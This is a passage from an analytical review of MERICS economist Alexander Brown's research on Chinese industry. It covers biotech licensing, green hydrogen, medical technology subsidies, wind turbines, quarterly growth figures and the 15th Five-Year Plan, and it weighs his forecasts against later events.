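The headline values are maximums because they include milestone payments that fall due only if a drug succeeds, and most experimental drugs fail. Fierce Biotech's *After 230% deal size explosion, China is no longer the 'bargain basement'* (2026) puts upfront payments at USD 5.6 billion in 2025, up from USD 1.1 billion in 2022. The 2025 figure is roughly 4 percent of that year's headline total, although the two come from different counts of deals. It is also about 4 percent of the CNY 1,100 billion that the report gives as the size of China's biopharma industry in 2023.

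So the industry as a whole doesn't depend on foreign licences, but a smaller group of companies with expensive new drugs and few sales does. The report's wording, "especially for its most advanced products", allows for this. Two Yicai articles also support it. In *Chinese Innovative Drugs' Int'l Growth, Marketing Still Need Progress*, from September 2026, experts thought that Chinese firms were still weak at developing and selling drugs worldwide by themselves. Trade in the other direction is tiny. *Chinese Drugmakers' Potential In-Licensing Deals to Likely Double to Over USD2 Billion* gives the expected 2026 total for the rights that Chinese companies buy from others.

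The report discussed the Biosecure Act, which restricts US government business with certain Chinese biotech firms, as a bill that might never pass, but it is now law. On 8 June 2026, the Pentagon put WuXi AppTec, a large contract research and manufacturing company, on its list of "Chinese military companies", which also made it a "biotechnology company of concern" under the act, as Serebrov reported in *Wuxi Apptec insists it's 'not a Chinese military company'*. The company sued and won a preliminary injunction in August, and the Pentagon took it off the list in November. The government can still list it again, according to Zhang (2026) in *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

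BGI has fared worse. In October 2026, the US government banned imports from BGI Genomics, MGI and a third company in the group over alleged ties to forced labour in Xinjiang, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Bans Imports From Three Chinese Genomic Companies* (2026). Brown and Groenewegen-Lau had correctly expected the group to face an "uphill battle" abroad.

But none of this has closed the market for drug licences. The law and the lists mostly cover particular companies and the services or machines they sell, while a licence transfers the rights to a molecule to a Western owner. Proposed US rules on outbound investment, which now include biotechnology, may affect the start-ups' funding more directly. The warning that China's sector would fall back to simpler products will remain untested until a restriction cuts off the buyers.

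The dependence is also mutual. In a May 2024 survey of 124 American biotech firms, 79 percent worked with manufacturers in China. This gives the US government a reason to go slowly, which the report could have emphasized more.

### Green hydrogen

*China's nascent green hydrogen sector* (2022), Brown's earlier MERICS study with Grünberg, covers a much younger industry. Green hydrogen is made by using renewable electricity to split water in an electrolyser. It could replace coal and gas in steelmaking and chemicals, but China made hardly any. About 80 percent of the country's hydrogen came from coal or gas, according to MERICS's *Green hydrogen in China, with Alexander Brown and Nis Grünberg*, and Grünberg put the carbon-free share at 1 percent in a MERICS video on China's hydrogen ambitions.

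The two authors still expected rapid growth within a decade. Their main evidence was that provinces, cities and companies were already going far beyond the national plan's cautious targets. They also saw that Beijing put building the industry ahead of making it green. In a video for MERICS, Brown added that Chinese equipment makers were catching up with European ones and had started exporting to other markets.

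They were right about supply. Energy Partnership's *China's Hydrogen Sector 2025* (2025), a Sino-German overview, describes notable growth in electrolyser capacity. Prices for the core of one type of electrolyser fell by 40 percent between 2022 and 2024, according to Sinolytics' *China hydrogen sector*, though the consultancy sells advice on China. But coal remained the main source of hydrogen, and pipelines and other infrastructure were scarce.

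Demand has been the bigger disappointment. China's four listed makers of hydrogen equipment all reported significant losses for 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the sector. An executive at a Chinese hydrogen company expected 40 percent of firms to close by the end of 2026 and the rest not to make a profit until 2029. Few buyers will sign long contracts while green hydrogen is expensive, and the price won't fall much without those contracts.

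Beijing has responded with a new national programme, announced soon after the 15th Five-Year Plan. Isadora Wang of the research group Transition Asia doubts that subsidies can sustain the industry if steelmakers and their customers don't want to pay for cleaner steel. Her comment appears in the Eco-Business article *China's new hydrogen push could be a step towards cleaner steel*, for which the news site Dialogue Earth interviewed experts. The International Energy Agency is more hopeful and thinks green hydrogen in China could compete on cost by the end of the decade.

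Weak demand in China may increase competition for European equipment makers. Chinese companies with idle factories and falling prices have good reason to look for customers abroad, although local content rules in the EU and India will keep some of them out. The solar industry went through something similar, so Brown's comparison with solar panels may hold for the losses as well as the growth.

### Medical technology

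*Investigating state support for China's medical technology companies*, a MERICS report from November 2023, falls between Brown's sector studies and his work on individual firms. He and four colleagues tried to estimate the value of state support for Chinese makers of medical equipment. They found that the measurable financial support had grown. They also described biased purchasing by hospitals and regulatory barriers against foreign firms, but lacked the data to estimate their value.

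This gap is serious because subsidies appear in a company's accounts, but a hospital's decision not to buy a scanner from a German supplier isn't recorded anywhere. As with the Little Giants, a willing customer may be worth more than a grant, so the measured total probably understates the state's help by a wide margin. The study acknowledges this limitation, and its figures are best treated as a minimum.

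Soon afterwards, in April 2024, the EU began to investigate China's public purchasing of medical devices (Fortune, 2024), which the report couldn't measure. Chinese authorities had imposed strict requirements to buy domestic products in many categories. An EU report supported the complaint with trade figures showing that China went from a deficit of EUR 1.3 billion in these devices in 2019 to a surplus of EUR 5.2 billion in 2020. That change is weak evidence about purchasing rules, because 2020 was the first year of the pandemic and Europe was buying medical supplies wherever it could.

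### Ming Yang and the European wind market

Brown's December 2025 MERICS comment on Ming Yang, *Knocking on the door*, covers only the final stage, when a strong Chinese industry tries to sell in Europe. Ming Yang, the world's fourth-largest wind turbine maker, announced plans in October 2025 to invest up to GBP 1.5 billion in an offshore turbine factory in Scotland. The factory could open by late 2028 and supply Britain and the rest of Europe.

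Chinese wind turbine manufacturers dominate world production and offer lower prices and deferred payment, yet their exports made up less than 1 percent of Europe's wind capacity. Brown attributed this to buyers' worries about servicing and spare parts, and increasingly to political unease about foreign influence over power supplies. A factory in Scotland would help with servicing and bring jobs, but it would do little to reduce the political unease. He expected the company's plans for the EU to run into trouble and wrote that the EU should not sacrifice its security for cooperation on green technology.

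His example was Waterkant, a German offshore wind farm where Siemens Energy replaced Ming Yang "following scrutiny by the German government". The cause is less clearly political than Brown's wording suggests, since Dialogue Earth's *China's offshore wind companies seek a Europe foothold* reports that the developer, Luxcara, officially called the switch a commercial decision.

His general forecast has held up well, and trouble came sooner than he suggested. By May 2026 Ming Yang had suffered a setback in Britain, which it had hoped to use as its way into Europe, according to Caixin's *Ming Yang's U.K. Knock-Back Highlights Challenges for Chinese Wind Firms in Europe* (2026).

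### The choice of sectors

Studying one industry from the laboratory to the customer is a good way to find out what is holding it back. Research funding would do little for a Chinese drug developer whose main problem is the price insurers pay, or for an electrolyser maker without buyers. National totals for subsidies or patents would not show these problems.

Case studies are much weaker at showing what state support achieved. China's biotech patents rose sixteenfold between 2010 and 2023, but in those years Beijing also reformed drug approval and adopted international standards for trials, while foreign companies brought in money and expertise. A case study can show the order of these events but not how much each one contributed.

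Brown and his colleagues also chose industries that Beijing was promoting and that mattered to European competitors. That suits the institute's readers and the ministry that paid for the biotechnology report. But to judge whether the policy works, he would need to compare these industries with others that did well with little help, and with promoted industries that failed. The studies also leave out consumer services and most ordinary manufacturing, although they employ far more people than biotechnology or hydrogen.

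## Reading official statistics and plans: growth, investment and the 15th Five-Year Plan

The drug developers and electrolyser makers in Brown's sector studies struggled with weak demand in China. His work on the whole economy describes the same problem, with Chinese factories making more than the country's households and companies will buy and exporting the surplus.

### The quarterly reviews

MERICS reviews the Chinese economy after each quarter's official figures come out. The table covers the reviews that Brown has led or shared since October 2025. Fixed investment means spending on buildings, infrastructure and machinery.

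| Quarter | Authors | GDP growth | Exports | Fixed investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | Brown, Mischer | 4.8% | up 6.3% | down 0.5% over nine months |
| Q4 2025 | Brown | 4.5% | record trade surplus for the year | down over the full year |
| Q1 2026 | Brown | 5.0% | – | up 7.1% at state-owned firms |
| Q2 2026 | Brown, Mischer | 4.3% | up 27% in June | down 5.7% over six months |

In *China's economic policy holds line as growth weakens* (2025), MERICS's October review, Brown and Mischer blamed the slowdown mainly on Beijing's own choices. Chinese officials tended to blame the world economy, even though exports were doing well. The causes were a long property slump and households that preferred to save. Retail sales growth fell from 6.4 percent in May to 3 percent in September. Subsidies for trading in old appliances had helped raise growth in household electronics sales to 53 percent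 in May, but it fell to 3.3 percent by September.

The two authors expected China to meet its growth target of about 5 percent and its trade surplus to pass USD 1 trillion. Both forecasts were right. In MERICS's *China's economy in Q4* (2026), Brown reported 5 percent growth and a surplus of USD 1.2 trillion. The two authors also thought that the export boom "may soon approach its limits" because other countries were objecting to the imbalance, but this was wrong, at least for the following year.

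By July 2026 exports were growing much faster and the domestic economy was in worse shape. MERICS's *China's economy in Q2* (2026) reports that property investment fell 18 percent in the first half of the year, the largest half-year fall on record. Spending on roads, schools and hospitals also fell, which Brown and Mischer took as a sign that local governments had run out of money. Domestic car sales fell 16.1 percent in June, while car exports rose 70 percent. Growth was also becoming less evenly spread. Jiangsu and Zhejiang, two coastal provinces strong in chips, biotechnology and robots, did well, but manufacturing in the northeast shrank.

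They expected Beijing to announce some extra spending and otherwise rely on exports, which bring quick growth without new debt. Getting households to spend more would take difficult reforms and several years.

Net exports, meaning exports minus imports, fit this argument less well. They supplied 20.9 percent of growth in the second quarter of 2026, or about 0.9 of the 4.3 percentage points, compared with apparently around 30 percent in 2025. Exports may have prevented a sharper slowdown, but on this measure China depended on them less than it had the year before.

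Growth recovered slightly to 4.5 percent in the third quarter, according to ABC News' *China's economy accelerates on robust exports as domestic weakness persists* (2026). Brown had been describing this pattern of robust exports and persistent domestic weakness for a year.

### Whether the official figures are right

All of this rests on Chinese government statistics, and Brown and Mischer have doubts about them. They warned in MERICS's *Solid GDP growth in Q2 masks China's challenges* (2025) that headline growth might look stronger than it was. In October they noted that the fall in investment should have hurt GDP more than it did, and that corporate borrowing had not fallen as sharply. They suggested that local governments might be underreporting investment to show they were obeying orders to cut overcapacity, whereas the more common worry is that local officials exaggerate their figures.

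MUFG Research, the research arm of a Japanese bank, has a simpler explanation. China calculates quarterly GDP by adding up what each industry produces, which favours supply over demand. A car that leaves the factory and sits unsold in a yard adds to GDP but not to retail sales or fixed investment. On this account, the two sets of figures can disagree without anyone reporting a false number.

In their October review, Brown and Mischer mistakenly wrote that investment fell by 0.5 percent "in September". MUFG Research gives that figure for the first nine months together. If the running total had not been negative before September, investment in that month alone must have dropped by roughly 4 percent or more, so the review understated September's decline.

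The most serious challenge comes from Rhodium Group, MERICS's partner in counting Chinese investment. Its *China's Economy* puts actual growth in 2025 below 3 percent, with a strong first half and a rate of around 1 percent late in the year. If that is right, China missed its target by a wide margin, and Brown's statement that it had met the target is true only of the official figures. His main argument would still hold, because Rhodium Group also sees weak domestic demand as the central problem. The reviews are therefore a better guide to which parts of the economy are weakening than to how fast it is growing overall.

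### Priorities of the 15th Five-Year Plan

China's parliament adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan in March 2026. In *Domestic obstacles, global opportunities*, Mischer and Brown (2026) ranked the plan's priorities by chapter order, section length, changes in wording and keyword frequency. This is a sensible approach because Chinese officials will also search the plan for signals. However, it measures emphasis, and the plan gives no monetary figures to check that emphasis against.

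They found these main priorities:

- economic security, including supply chains that foreign governments can't cut
- growth driven by innovation
- scientific and technological breakthroughs
- modernisation of industry, including old sectors such as steel and textiles
- a stronger domestic market

The plan gives a whole chapter to the last item, which seems to address the problem in the quarterly reviews. However, "demand" in the plan includes what companies buy from each other, and planners expect households to spend more if products improve. Mischer and Brown object that people need the income to buy them. The plan also promises more childcare and elderly care, and a closer link between wages and growth, but the two analysts expect these measures to come second to tools such as trade-in subsidies.

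Brown had predicted this before the plan was adopted. In February 2026 MERICS published his comment that the plan would "once again give consumers the cold shoulder".

The plan sets a target of 25 percent for the share of non-fossil sources in energy consumption by 2030, up from 21.7 percent in 2025. It also sets a target of cutting carbon dioxide emissions per unit of GDP by 17 percent, slightly less than the 18 percent in the previous plan. Mischer and Brown suggest that Beijing lowered this target because it had narrowly missed the last one. They give the earlier target as 18 percent in one sentence and 17.7 percent in the next, but 17.7 percent is probably the cut that China achieved.

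### The obstacles at home

Mischer and Brown think money is the first obstacle. The official deficit for 2026 is a record CNY 5.89 trillion, or 4 percent of GDP. This leaves out CNY 4.4 trillion of special purpose bonds and CNY 1.3 trillion of very long-term treasury bonds, which belong to a separate budget. Mischer and Brown write only that the true deficit is "significantly higher", but adding these bonds to the official deficit gives about 8 percent of GDP.

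Local governments matter most here because they account for more than 85 percent of spending in the main budget and over 90 percent of spending on industry. Their official debt was CNY 48 trillion in 2024. Companies they set up to borrow off the books owed another CNY 90 trillion to 110 trillion, according to estimates Mischer and Brown cite. The total is slightly more than China's GDP. Some of those companies own assets that earn money, so taxpayers won't have to repay all of the debt. Still, there are reports of unpaid public salaries, and some local governments have started fining companies on thin pretexts, a practice known as "deep-sea fishing".

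This is the best-supported part of the report. It relates directly to Brown's earlier subjects because the provinces and cities that certify small high-tech firms, build industrial parks and put money into guidance funds are in trouble.

The second obstacle is the slowdown. A burst of state investment lifted growth in early 2026 but faded by April. Private companies' investment was down 8.5 percent in June. Industrial profits fell from CNY 9.2 trillion in 2021 to CNY 7.2 trillion in 2025, and 23.8 percent of industrial companies lost money, almost double the share ten years earlier. Lower profits leave companies with less to spend on research at a time when the state also has less to give them.

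That reasoning is plausible, but the report has no figures showing that research spending has fallen. Companies in a price war may also cut other costs first, because a better product is one of the few ways to escape it.

Mischer and Brown consider the long-term problems even more serious. China's population is ageing, which makes a more generous welfare state expensive. Productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) grew by more than 4 percent a year in the 2000s, 2.3 percent in the 2010s and 1.7 percent between 2020 and 2023. The pandemic may exaggerate the latest decline, but growth had clearly slowed before it. They add that the plan's support for steel and textiles ties up money that newer industries could use better.

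Their weakest evidence is a fall in new start-ups from 51,302 in 2018 to 1,202 in 2023, which they link to disillusioned young people who no longer want to work so hard. These figures can't cover all new companies, since China registers millions of businesses a year. They probably come from a database of firms that attract investors, and such databases often add young companies late. The fall in venture capital since 2021 also explains a decline better than a change in attitudes does.

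### A more favourable view

In *Chinas Wirtschaft im dritten Quartal 2026*, an article for the Chinese state outlet China.org.cn, Eschke (2026) describes the economy much more positively. He doesn't assess the plan, but his figures are relevant to two of its priorities. High-tech manufacturing output grew by 14.3 percent in the first three quarters of 2026, and industrial robot output grew by 29.1 percent. Consumption contributed 46.7 percent of growth, slightly more than in the first half of the year.

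The consumption figure is less encouraging than it looks, because consumption's share of growth rises when investment falls, even if nobody spends more. By Eschke's own figures, retail sales of goods grew only 1.1 percent in September, which he presents as the best month in half a year.

The factory figures are a better objection to Mischer and Brown. Technology comes first in the plan, and high-tech output has so far grown quickly despite weak demand and strained budgets. China could well reach many of the plan's industrial goals but fall short on household consumption, which would leave it with more goods to export. This outcome is consistent with the report's argument, although the report's list of obstacles makes the whole plan look equally at risk.

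Officials may not carry out all of the plan. MERICS (2025) noted in October that Beijing wanted less duplication among local governments but had been reluctant to restrict funding or force companies to merge. It also found China's promise of balanced growth in imports and exports hard to believe, given how little the market had opened. Local officials have good reasons to ignore the central government on overcapacity. A factory that loses money still provides jobs and tax revenue, and closing it helps competitors in other provinces.

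### Opportunities abroad and the consequences for Europe

Mischer and Brown see several advantages for China as well as obstacles. American policy under Donald Trump is inconsistent, EU governments hesitate to defend their industries, and exports keep growth high enough to avoid unrest. China's political system also lets the leadership override opposition. They think these advantages could do harm in the long run, because a government that can rely on foreign customers can keep postponing reforms at home.

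According to the report's last paragraph, China's export-led growth could run into trouble if trade talks with the EU fail and the EU then takes tougher measures. This implies a recommendation for Europe, though the report doesn't list any. Several such measures were under discussion in mid-2026. The EU was reportedly drafting rules that would make European companies buy critical components from at least three suppliers, not all in the same country. French President Emmanuel Macron wanted a tool like the American one for imposing tariffs on countries that trade unfairly, and even Germany had become more willing to act.

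In the July review, published six days earlier, Brown and Mischer told EU policymakers not to expect any concessions, because China was too reliant on exports to give way. But that reliance could also make China more likely to give way, since it has more to lose if one of its largest foreign markets closes. The two positions are compatible if Beijing yields only to threats it believes, and the analysts evidently doubt that the EU can make a credible one. They don't estimate what such a threat would cost European companies that depend on Chinese parts.

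### Chinese investment in Europe

Besides trade, Brown has also worked on the yearly count of Chinese direct investment by MERICS and Rhodium Group. MERICS lists him as the third of five authors on the edition covering 2023, *Dwindling investments become more concentrated*. He is not listed as an author on the two editions before it or the two after it.

Rhodium Group builds the count from individual acquisitions and new plants instead of official data on capital flows, which are hard to interpret because companies route money through places such as Hong Kong and Luxembourg. The drawback is that a single large factory can change a year's total or put a small country at the top of the list.

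The word "dwindling" was soon out of date, because investment rebounded in 2024 from its 2023 low and reached a seven-year high in 2025, according to the titles of the next two editions. More investment may follow if the EU restricts imports, since companies can avoid tariffs by building factories in Europe.

### AI, robotics and chips

Brown's own writing on AI and semiconductors consists of remarks in broader work and contributions to the newsletter *MERICS China Industries*. He has published no separate study of either subject and no known view on AI safety.

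The newsletter is difficult to use as evidence of Brown's opinions because each issue usually covers three subjects under a joint byline, and any of the people listed could have written a given item. Brown and Sebastian signed the February 2022 issue, which had an item on robotics. The May 2023 item on AI appeared under their names and Kai von Carnap's. The October 2023 item on tax benefits for chip and machinery makers appeared under five names, including that of Hmaidi, the semiconductor specialist.

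It is safer to attribute the reviews and the plan report to Brown, though he shares the credit with Mischer. In October 2025, Brown and Mischer listed automation and AI among the causes of weak employment in China, along with poor demand and a mismatch between workers' skills and the available jobs. They didn't estimate how many jobs had been lost to AI. In the same MERICS review, they reported that chip exports were up 33.6 percent in September. In July 2026, they attributed part of the rise in Chinese producer prices to the worldwide AI boom, which had made high-tech goods more expensive. They also reported that Beijing had suspended exports of helium, which chipmakers need, to protect its own supply.

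In the plan report, Mischer and Brown observe that "digital and smart development" ranks higher than it did in the 14th plan. Beijing wants AI in steel mills and textile factories as well as in new industries. They also count China's continued access to foreign chip technology as an advantage, citing high-purity silicon and chip design software. Self-reliance ranks so high in the plan because foreign governments could withdraw that access.
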